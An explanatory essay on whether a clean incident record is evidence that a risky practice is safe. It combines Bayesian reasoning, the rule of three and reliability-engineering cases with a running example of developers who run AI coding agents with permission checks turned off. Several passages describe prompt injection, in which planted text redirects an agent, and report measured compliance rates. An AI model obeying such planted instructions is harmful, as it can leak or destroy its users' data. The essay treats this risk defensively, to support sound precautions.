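# Whether a lack of observed incidents is evidence that a risky practice is safe

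## What does it mean to say a practice is safe because nothing has gone wrong?

People often judge whether a practice is safe by how it has gone so far. A driver who never wears a seat belt points to twenty years without an injury. A company keeps running an old piece of software because it has never caused trouble. Both conclude that what they do is safe because they have done it many times and nothing has gone wrong. Much of what anyone knows about risk comes from experience, so this reasoning is worth taking seriously. But a practice can also have an accident-free record for reasons that have little to do with safety.

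A *practice* here is a way of doing something whose safety is in question, such as driving without a seat belt. An *incident* is an event in which the practice causes harm or gives someone unauthorized access, whether or not anyone notices. A *clean record* is a period, or a number of uses, with no observed incident.

Software developers often use the argument about a *dependency*, which is software written by others that a program needs in order to run. More recently they have used it about the *AI agent*, an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent can go wrong through its own mistake or through *prompt injection*, which is text that someone plants in material an AI model reads, written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security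 Centre, current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so a web page that an agent opens for information can also redirect it.

The developer Peter Steinberger's 2025 post *Claude Code is my computer*, on steipete.me, is close to a pure example of the everyday argument that a practice is safe because nothing has gone wrong. He ran Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, with all permission requests turned off. By his account, Anthropic's documentation reserved that setting for isolated containers with no internet connection. He granted that a rogue prompt could in theory wreck his system, and he kept hourly backups, "but after two months I've had zero incidents". Another developer's post, *I ran Claude Code on the server in bypass mode*, similarly reports almost no mistakes on a live server, and none that were fatal.

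These habits are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that users who do see permission prompts approve 97% of them. People can also rely on the argument without stating it. Granola's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* describes a developer approving one harmless request after another until "the last ten were fine. Probably fine. Approve." Some who work this way are uneasy about it. In a talk published as *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", said he gets enormous value from agents with as few restrictions as possible but is deeply concerned about the risks.

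### Exposures and test occasions

Suppose a developer has let an AI agent act unsupervised 1,000 times and knows of no harm, but the agent read text containing a prompt injection in only 20 of those runs. These figures are invented, and a real developer would usually know the total number of runs but have no idea how many involved a prompt injection.

Each of the 1,000 runs is an *exposure*, meaning one use of the practice, whether or not anything in it could have caused a failure. Each of the 20 is also a *test occasion*, an exposure in which the danger is actually present. The other 980 runs would have ended without incident even with an agent that obeys every instruction it reads, so they give no evidence about how this agent handles hostile text.

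A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt may make thousands of trips, but only a crash shows the effect of not wearing one, because a trip without a crash ends the same way with or without a belt.

Reliability engineers have long made this distinction, and they call a test occasion a "demand". The international standard IEC 61508, in extracts reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, separates safety functions that act only when needed, such as a car's anti-lock brakes, from those that work all the time, such as an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that engineers measure the first by the probability of failure per demand and the second by the probability of dangerous failure per hour. An hour of flight tests the aircraft's controls, but an hour of driving tests anti-lock brakes only if someone brakes hard.

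An agent faces dangers of both sorts, and a single clean record for all of them makes this easy to miss. Nearly every run gives the agent some chance to blunder, by editing the wrong file or misreading a request, so the developer's 1,000 runs are close to 1,000 tests for ordinary blunders. The two developers' reports above are therefore real evidence that such blunders are seldom serious. But the same runs include only 20 tests for prompt injection. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is sustained performance of the required service under stated conditions, from security, which is protection against threats, including deliberate ones. A low error rate in normal work is mostly evidence about reliability.

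The number of test occasions also depends on the user. Zhao points out that two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure, because one often supplies the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. If one developer's agent works only on private code and another's reads strangers' bug reports, 1,000 runs of each could include very different numbers of test occasions.

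A practice can be repeated many times without being tested under the condition that would make it fail. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed in 1996. Its builders had reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4 and cut back on testing because of the earlier rocket's record. Schäbe and Braband assume for their analysis that the subsystem had worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. But Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4, fast enough to crash both guidance computers. Even 116 error-free missions would therefore not have tested the subsystem under the condition that destroyed Ariane 5.

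Another case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in at least six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults occurred only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The fault had been there from the start, but using the machine could reveal it only once operators had enough practice to type that fast.

Not every untested weakness deserves worry. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each appear, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would improve reliability less than removing one that appears every five years. If test occasions are rare and will stay rare, their rarity is a reason to expect little harm. The developer with 20 test occasions in 1,000 runs has some protection from that alone, as long as the proportion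 holds.

### From danger to record

An incident appears in the record only if the danger is present, the practice fails, harm follows, someone notices the harm, and someone writes it down. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the record stays clean.

The first link breaks in the developer's 980 quiet runs. Hostile text does seem to be scarce, at least on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known forms of planted instruction and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. That figure can't be converted into a rate per run, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar ones and agents also read emails and code. Still, the invented 20 in 1,000 may well be too high.

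At the second link, the agent reads the hostile text and may or may not obey it. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarize pages with planted instructions. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Some of the hostile text in circulation is also weak. In 2026, Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and people experimenting. It judged even an instruction to delete all the user's files unlikely to succeed. Twenty encounters with pranks would therefore test the agent much less severely than twenty with a skilled attacker's work.

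Third, the agent may obey the planted text and still do no harm, for example by sending a password to an address that no longer exists or deleting a folder that the developer can restore in a minute. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, treats the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as a separate element of risk, alongside exposure to a hazard and the occurrence of a hazardous event. Backups like Steinberger's limit the harm from deleted files, but they don't help when files have been copied.

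If harm does follow, an incident has happened, and the last two links are whether someone notices it and whether they report it. A developer will soon notice that a folder has been deleted, but may not notice that a password has been stolen, because the password is still there. Zhao makes the same point about software testing, where the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred can miss failures. Even someone who notices an incident may repair the damage and tell nobody. The chance that an incident is both noticed and reported is its *detection probability*.

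Schäbe and Braband set conditions on any argument from past use. The past use must be representative of the future use, observers must be able to see every failure, and someone must record both the failures and the time in use. Without a record of the time in use, "nothing has happened" may describe ten uses or ten thousand.

A serious injury in a crash is hard to overlook, so the unbelted driver's clean record nearly always means that there was no serious crash. The developer's clean record could mean that hostile text was rare, that the agent resisted it, that an attack failed for some other reason, or that a theft went unnoticed. Of these explanations, the developer would like to claim only the agent's resistance. How strongly the record supports that explanation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the record is if the agent resists attacks than if it does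 not.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The word "safe" needs as much care as the incident record. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They call this a misunderstanding because every product carries some risk, and they advise writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which leaves open how to decide what is tolerable. People who call something safe may be making any of three claims.

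People who call a practice safe because nothing has gone wrong may mean that the chance of harm is low. They may mean that the expected harm, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, is low. Or they may mean that no further precaution is worth the money or effort. Technical writers use "risk" for both the chance of harm and the expected harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains. The use of "risk" for expected harm entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many fields.

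A practice can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose an agent has the password to the only copy of a company's customer database, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it, and the loss would cost £5 million. The chance of harm is low, and most developers could make 1,000 such runs without seeing it happen. But the expected harm is £500 a run, far more than the hour of work a run might save is worth. If the company keeps a second copy where the agent can't reach it, a loss costs £5,000 and the expected harm drops to 50 pence a run. The agent is just as likely to destroy the original in both cases, so a clean record would look the same and can't show how bad an incident would have been.

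The second copy also involves the third meaning, because it costs so little compared with the loss it prevents. British law sets a test of this kind for employers, who must reduce workplace risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates the test with two extremes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly out of proportion, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. In cases between these extremes, the law favours precaution. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, whereas the British test requires the measure unless the sacrifice is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where an employer has done everything the test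 requires, and an employer can also fail the test without having had an accident.

This third standard properly accounts for the burden of precautions. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, so the case for belts can be strong even though most trips end safely. Supervising an agent takes longer, and Steinberger estimated that he saved an hour a day by not doing it. If people approve 97% of requests, many of them by reflex, then a developer who turns the requests off may be giving up less protection than it seems. This is roughly Granola's argument, and it is a fair point against permission prompts. It is weaker against running the agent in an isolated container or keeping valuable passwords out of its reach, since those precautions don't rely on anyone's attention. To choose among these precautions, a developer would need to know how burdensome each one is and how much harm it prevents,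 and can't learn either from two months with zero incidents.

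## When is a lack of incidents evidence at all?

People who distrust a clean record often reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer traces the earliest known use of the phrase to an 1895 dispute among geologists about some boulders in England that had plainly come from elsewhere. Most thought that glaciers had carried them, but Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. He asked why there was no moraine, the bank of sediment that a glacier leaves at its front, if a glacier had been there. Thomas Sheppard replied with the phrase, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

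Two years later Bell himself used an absence as evidence. He rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land, because a sea that size would have left traces in many places and geologists had found hardly any. This need not be a contradiction, because missing evidence can mean little or a lot, depending on how likely people were to find it if the claim were true. Probability theory makes this exact, and the same calculation applies to a practice with no known incidents.

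### How far a clean record should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of an observation. Its simplest form uses odds, where odds of 1 to 9 mean a 10% chance:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a clean record is the probability of such a record if the practice is safe, divided by its probability if the practice is unsafe. According to a related principle, the Law of Likelihood, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and this ratio alone measures how strongly. Two people with very different opinions of AI agents can therefore agree on how much a record should shift their views, even if they reach different conclusions.

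Calculating the ratio requires putting numbers on "safe" and "unsafe". In the earlier example, the developer's 1,000 runs included 20 encounters with hostile text. Suppose that a weak agent causes an incident in 10% of such encounters and a robust one in 0.1%, that the encounters are independent, and that the developer would notice every incident. The probability of getting through all 20 without an incident is then 0.9^20, or about 12%, for the weak agent and 98% for the robust one. The ratio is therefore about 8 to 1 in favour of the robust agent.

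If the developer initially thought the two equally likely, the chance that the agent is the robust one rises from 50% to 89%. A more sceptical developer, who began at 10%, should now put it at about 47%. The same record should make both developers more confident, but the sceptic still has reason to be careful.

The ratio depends heavily on how many test occasions there were and on which failure rates the developer is trying to tell apart:

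| Test occasions with no incident | Support for 0.1% over 10% | Support for 0.001% over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.001 to 1 |
| 20 | 8 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 100 | 34,000 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A record with no test occasions provides no evidence, however many runs it covers. Twenty test occasions without an incident cast real doubt on whether the agent is the weak one, and 100 almost rule it out. But the right-hand column barely changes, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 encounters will usually get through 20 or even 100 of them without failing, and so will an agent that fails once in 100,000. To favour the better of those two by 8 to 1, the developer would need about 2,100 test occasions without an incident, which would take 105,000 runs at 20 test occasions per 1,000 runs.

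Whether this matters depends on what the agent could damage. With the £5 million customer database at stake, the expected loss per encounter is £5,000 at the higher of these two rates and £50 at the lower, and the developer can't use their record to distinguish between the two.

### Why silence counts at least slightly

Every ratio in the table is above 1 except where there were no test occasions. This is because, under either hypothesis, the probabilities of an incident and of no incident add up to 1, so if an incident is more probable with the weak agent, no incident is more probable with the robust one. Anyone who would count an incident against an agent must therefore count the absence of one in the agent's favour. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it.

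Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes the same argument in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on Read the Sequences. He points out that a person's present confidence in a claim is a weighted average of how confident they would be after seeing the evidence and after failing to see it. If seeing the evidence would raise their confidence, failing to see it must lower it.

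The averaging also explains how a lack of incidents can be very weak evidence. Suppose the developer thinks failure rates of 0.1% and 0.001% are equally likely, with 20 test occasions ahead. An incident would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 99%. No incident would lower it only to 49.5%, because 20 occasions without an incident are very likely at either rate. The two results still average to 50% when weighted by their probabilities, since the chance of an incident is only about 1%.

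Yudkowsky's own example is of someone who treated a lack of incidents as evidence of danger. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to the California politician Earl Warren that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that a coordinated attack was coming. The United States went on to intern Japanese Americans. Yudkowsky grants that secret saboteurs might wait, so a quiet period is only weak evidence against them, but quiet is still more probable if there are no saboteurs. Likewise, attackers may have reasons to leave an AI agent alone for now, which makes a quiet year less reassuring but can't make it a sign of an attack.

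### Looking, and being able to see

The proof has conditions that people often fail to meet when they talk about safety. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, takes "absence of evidence" to mean that someone looked for evidence and didn't find it. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by. But a person who never looks at the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It is also 1 if the person looks but a friend always covers the tracks. Stephens applies this to medicines. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that it has none. Likewise, if a developer never checks where an agent has sent data, seeing no sign of theft is no evidence that none occurred.

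According to Stephens, the philosopher Douglas Walton held that in sound arguments from a lack of evidence, the person can add the premise that they would have evidence of the claim if it were true. Someone under a tin roof who hears nothing can conclude that it isn't raining, because rain on tin is loud. The same person has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter, but they would have none even if there were a storm, so they can't conclude that there isn't one.

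Few real cases are as clear as either of these. The philosopher Elliott Sober replaced Walton's all-or-nothing premise with probabilities. He also distinguished "it did not happen" from "I did not observe it", which are easy to confuse. His main example is fossils. If two species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, creatures intermediate between them must once have lived. Discovering that none ever lived would refute the shared ancestry, but not having found a fossil of one counts only slightly against it, since few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. According to Brewer, Sober thinks the slogan is strictly false but survives because, when something makes only a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

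A clean record can only show that nobody observed an incident, not that none occurred. The 8 to 1 ratio in the example assumed that the developer would notice every incident. If the developer would notice only one in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1.

The way people collect observations can also make them useless as evidence. Sober borrows an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone casts a net into a lake and catches only fish more than ten inches long. If the net could catch fish of any size, this would be strong evidence that all the fish in the lake are that long. If only half of them were, a random catch of 20 would contain only long fish about once in a million tries. But if the holes in the net let every shorter fish escape, the catch would look the same whatever was in the lake, however many fish it contained. A company has the same problem when it judges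 its agents by the success stories its staff choose to share. So does anyone who asks living drivers whether going without a seat belt is deadly, because the drivers who died can't answer.

### How people judge these arguments

Logicians call the inference from missing evidence the argument from ignorance, and textbooks have long called it a fallacy. The standard bad example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute the weakness of this argument to its content. Nobody has a reliable test for ghosts, and there was little reason to believe in them beforehand. The argument "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" also relies on missing evidence, but it can be a good argument if the trials were good.

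In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) had already tested whether ordinary people see the difference. They used invented dialogues on two topics, one of them a drug's side effects. As Bayes' rule predicts, people found an argument more convincing when its evidence came from 50 studies rather than one, when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards its conclusion, and when it rested on finding an effect rather than on failing to find one.

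The difference between one study and 50 is obvious, so the next test was subtler. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read dialogues on four public issues, such as the privatization of transport and the dangers of cloning. This time the researchers varied how reliable the source was. In the transport dialogue, the evidence came either from members of a research body or from passers-by interviewed in the street for television. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments from the more reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from the less reliable ones 3.21. The type of argument and the strength of prior belief had real but small effects. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while arguments averaged 4.47 when prior belief was stronger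 and 4.32 when it was weaker.

These results are about what people find convincing, and most of the participants were from one university. But they suggest that people can weigh negative evidence sensibly when told how much there is and where it came from. A colleague who mentions two months without incidents rarely says how many of the runs were real tests, or how anyone would have noticed a failure.

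### How complete is the record?

A railway timetable lists every stop a train makes, so if Oxford isn't on the list, the train doesn't stop there. The inference works because the list is complete, a property philosophers call *epistemic closure*. Hahn and colleagues argue that closure comes in degrees. In their example, the organizer of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that Smith is coming. The more people have replied, the more confident we should be that he is coming, and if everyone has replied, he is.

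They tested the idea on 72 undergraduates, with arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a train timetable and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. How convincing participants found an argument from silence varied with the kind of record, and even some arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts were fairly convincing. For example, when a catalogue did not list a book as missing from the shelf, participants were fairly willing to conclude that it was there, with an average rating of 6.16 out of 10.

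In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) expressed closure as a formula that allows a source three responses: yes, no, or nothing on the subject. Silence is evidence against a claim if the source would be less likely to stay silent when the claim is true than when it is false. They asked 95 undergraduates whether a fictional applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics. When his maths teacher wrote only that James was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who saw James once a term had no reliable effect, because the tutor might well know nothing about his maths. Similarly, if a company's report on its AI agent praises the agent's speed but doesn't mention attacks, the omission is a bad sign if the company has tested for them, but very weak evidence if it hasn't.

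A lack of incidents is evidence of safety only if any harm would have had time to appear. After bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, "mad cow disease") appeared in British cattle in 1986, officials repeated for years that there was no evidence that it could pass to humans. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, notes that this was true at first. But it was misleading, because diseases in this family can take decades to produce symptoms, so human cases could not have shown up yet even if people were already infected. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE had passed to humans.

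Cummings contrasts this with a 1987 conclusion about scrapie, a related disease of sheep. Researchers had spent 15 years in France studying the human disease that scrapie might have caused, reviewed the world literature and found no case of transmission. In her view they were entitled to conclude that scrapie does not infect people, because the record was long and they had searched all of it. But that conclusion then became a basis for judging the risk from BSE, much as the guidance system's good record on Ariane 4 was used as an argument about Ariane 5.

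### What can be said for the slogan

Strevens accepts that absence is always some evidence, but he thinks the slogan can sensibly mean that absence is usually not *objective* evidence, because people can't agree on the probabilities. If an expedition finds an intermediate fossil, nobody can doubt that the creature existed, but the weight of finding none depends on how likely the creature was to leave a fossil where the expedition dug, and experts will disagree about that. They agree that finding none counts against the creature's existence but not on how strongly, so they can't tell whether it never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

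The developer, for example, does not know what share of the agent's runs contain hostile text. Call that share *q*. The probability of an incident in any one run is *q* × 10% for the weak agent and *q* × 0.1% for the robust one, so *q* cancels out and an incident favours the weak agent by 100 to 1. The strength of the evidence from a clean run does depend on *q*. A clean run favours the robust agent by 1.1 to 1 if every run contains hostile text, but by only 1.002 to 1 if one run in 50 does. A single incident would therefore settle most of an argument about whether the agent is weak or robust, but two careful people could reasonably disagree about how strongly a thousand clean runs support the robust one.

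Strevens says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and he thinks it may go too far, since it would mean that no unfinished search, however long, could count as scientific evidence. How strongly the slogan applies to safety claims depends on whether anyone can count the test occasions. Every hour of flight tests an aircraft's controls, so engineers who disagree about much else can work out the same ratio from the same flight log. Researchers can also count the tests of an AI agent if they plant the hostile text themselves, as Khodayari and colleagues did in their 5,200 trials, although people may still disagree about whether real attackers would write anything similar.

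Brewer makes the opposite objection, that the probabilistic account gives absence too little weight. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some kinds of rock that may form only where plates move, such as blueschist, are almost entirely missing from before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate movement started only after that. Brewer thinks geologists are right to treat the missing rocks as evidence because doing so gives them something to investigate, even though so little survives from the deep past that the evidence might seem negligible. Stern has had to argue that the rocks would have survived, and his opponents have had to explain what destroyed them or why they never formed. If his opponents' explanations fail, the absence becomes strong evidence.

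This is good advice for research, but only part of it carries over to safety. Brewer recommends acting as if the hypothesis were true for the sake of further inquiry. A geologist who does so and turns out to be wrong has lost some time, but a developer who gives an agent valuable passwords on the same provisional basis could lose whatever the passwords protect. The developer can investigate in a similar way without taking that risk. Stern argues that if rocks survived from before and after a period, rocks from the period itself should have survived too. Similarly, a company could send its own agent a harmless imitation attack in January and another in June. If its monitoring catches both, it would probably have caught a real incident of the same kind in between, unless someone had switched the monitoring off for part of that time.

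## How much safety can a clean record show?

The likelihood ratios above compared failure rates the developer had chosen in advance. Most people who point to a clean record have no particular rates in mind. They know how many times they have done something without an incident and want to know how often it could still go wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a practice fails with probability *p* on each occasion and the occasions are independent. The probability of *n* occasions without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so at some rate this record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

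(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if a practice has been tried n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. Finding the probability that the true rate is below 3/n would also require information about which failure rates were plausible beforehand, so the bound doesn't show that this probability is 95%, as people often assume.

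Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples include a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats these examples. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule when they read a report of more than 30 patients who had an operation without complications.

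For the developer with 1,000 clean runs, 3/n gives a bound of 0.3% on incidents per run. If only the 20 encounters with hostile text count, the bound is about 14% per encounter (3/n gives 15%, because it is slightly off for small n). The two bounds are consistent as long as one run in 50 contains hostile text, since 14% of one-fiftieth is about 0.3%. If the developer then lets the agent read strangers' bug reports, and one run in five contains hostile text, the same record is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3% per run, ten times the earlier bound.

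An upper bound of 0.3% is low only if an incident would cost little. With the £5 million database at stake, the expected loss could be as high as £15,000 a run. The developer would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the future resembles the past. If the 20 hostile texts were all copies of one prank, they amount to little more than a single trial, for which the bound is 95%. If the developer switched to a new AI model after 900 runs, only the last 100 directly test the new one. The bound is also too low if an incident went unnoticed.

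### From a bound to a forecast

A bound doesn't tell the developer how likely the next 20 encounters are to go well. To forecast that, they must first say how probable each failure rate was before the record began. Statisticians call this a prior distribution, or *prior*. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of k clean occasions in a row is 1/(k + 1). The chance of m more clean occasions after n is the chance of n + m in a row divided by the chance of n in a row:

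(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m is 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 clean encounters, the developer would have a 95% chance of getting through the next one, a 51% chance of getting through the next 20 and a 17% chance of getting through the next 100. When m equals n, the probability is always just over a half, so if the record is the only evidence, the chance of an equally long clean run is about even. The formula needs the same assumptions as the rule of three, plus the uniform prior.

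People usually have other evidence besides the record. Someone who has driven unbelted for twenty years without injury doesn't have a 50% chance of being injured in the next twenty, because accident statistics show that serious crashes are rarer than that. The uniform prior is also strange because it gives an untested agent a 50% chance of failing the first time it encounters hostile text, although the highest compliance rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured was 8%.

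Statisticians have proposed other priors that are meant to express ignorance, but Winkler and colleagues show that these give very different results when there have been no failures. For 20 clean trials, the uniform prior gives a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 13.3%. Other supposedly neutral priors can bring that limit arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should base their priors on what they already know.

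Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the standard agent's. A hospital that compared these two figures would keep the standard agent despite the new one's clean record.

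Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one. They put its expected risk at 0.15%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75%, and fit a standard curve to those two judgments. After the 167 patients, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.11%.

This is a big drop for so little evidence, since even with the old agent, 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time. Most of the drop comes from the curve. Fitting the curve to the two judgments also commits the hospital to a two-in-three chance that the new agent's risk was below one in a million all along, which nobody had claimed. An informative prior can include real knowledge that the rule of three leaves out, but it can also include beliefs that nobody has examined.

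Winkler and colleagues also warn that a conservative estimate of a test's false-alarm rate can make an illness look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had never given one. The rule of three gives a conservative upper limit of 0.023% for the false-alarm rate. The disorder affects only one baby in 250,000, so at that rate Casey's chance of having it was about 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-alarm rate, one in 14,000, her chance was 5.3%, more than twice as high.

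A high estimate of one probability is therefore cautious only if raising it leads to a safer decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, making the result more extreme than the 5% level suggests. Someone choosing between precautions would do better with a best estimate and an honest account of its uncertainty.

### Failure rates too low to test

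A bound of one in a thousand is good enough for many everyday purposes, but airliners need a much lower one. American aviation guidance set a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not extravagant, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

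They asked how long software would have to run without failing before its record justified such a figure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. Under these assumptions, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of lasting another t hours. This is the earlier forecast with hours in place of occasions. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the software must already have run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

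An observer who starts with a strong opinion needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that opinion. In one of their examples, someone wants to conclude that there is an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe this before the test starts.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight and calculated how long engineers would expect to test it before seeing one failure, again assuming a constant failure rate. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

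Fixing each fault as it appears does not help much either. The faults that cause failures most often show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a further period without failures before they can trust the repair.

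Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system has to act only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can create the test occasions themselves, and testing that would otherwise take over a million years takes 16 days. Planting hostile text for an agent, instead of waiting for it to turn up, has the same advantage. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up testing in the same way. They must also check whether each answer was right, which may take longer than producing it.

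Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but they argue that nobody could have known this in advance from testing. They suggest designing systems so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. For example, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred engineers from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms.

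Yet airliners enter service with far less than a billion hours of testing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers an explanation that starts with careful development and review, which give assessors some confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. Software without such a fault will never fail dangerously, so that confidence applies to any number of flights. If there is a fault, a clean record suggests that it causes failures rarely enough for the fleet to get through the next period without one. A type of aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights but hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime. At first, though, regulators need confidence only in six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months go well, the longer record supports a larger fleet for the next six.

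This makes the clean record useful, as long as each new stretch is not too long for the record behind it. A developer could extend an agent's access in the same gradual way, at least with respect to its ordinary blunders. The weak point is the initial confidence. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

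### The worst case that fits the evidence

The contrast agent example showed how a fitted curve can add beliefs that nobody holds. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues introduced a method to prevent this, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the tests.

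Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that some software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to know whether it fails less than once in 10,000. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly one in 100,000, the rate in that range least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, the unacceptable rate most likely to produce one. Even with this prior, if the tests are independent, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the target rises from 75% to 88% after 10,000 clean tests, and to 99.6% after 50,000.

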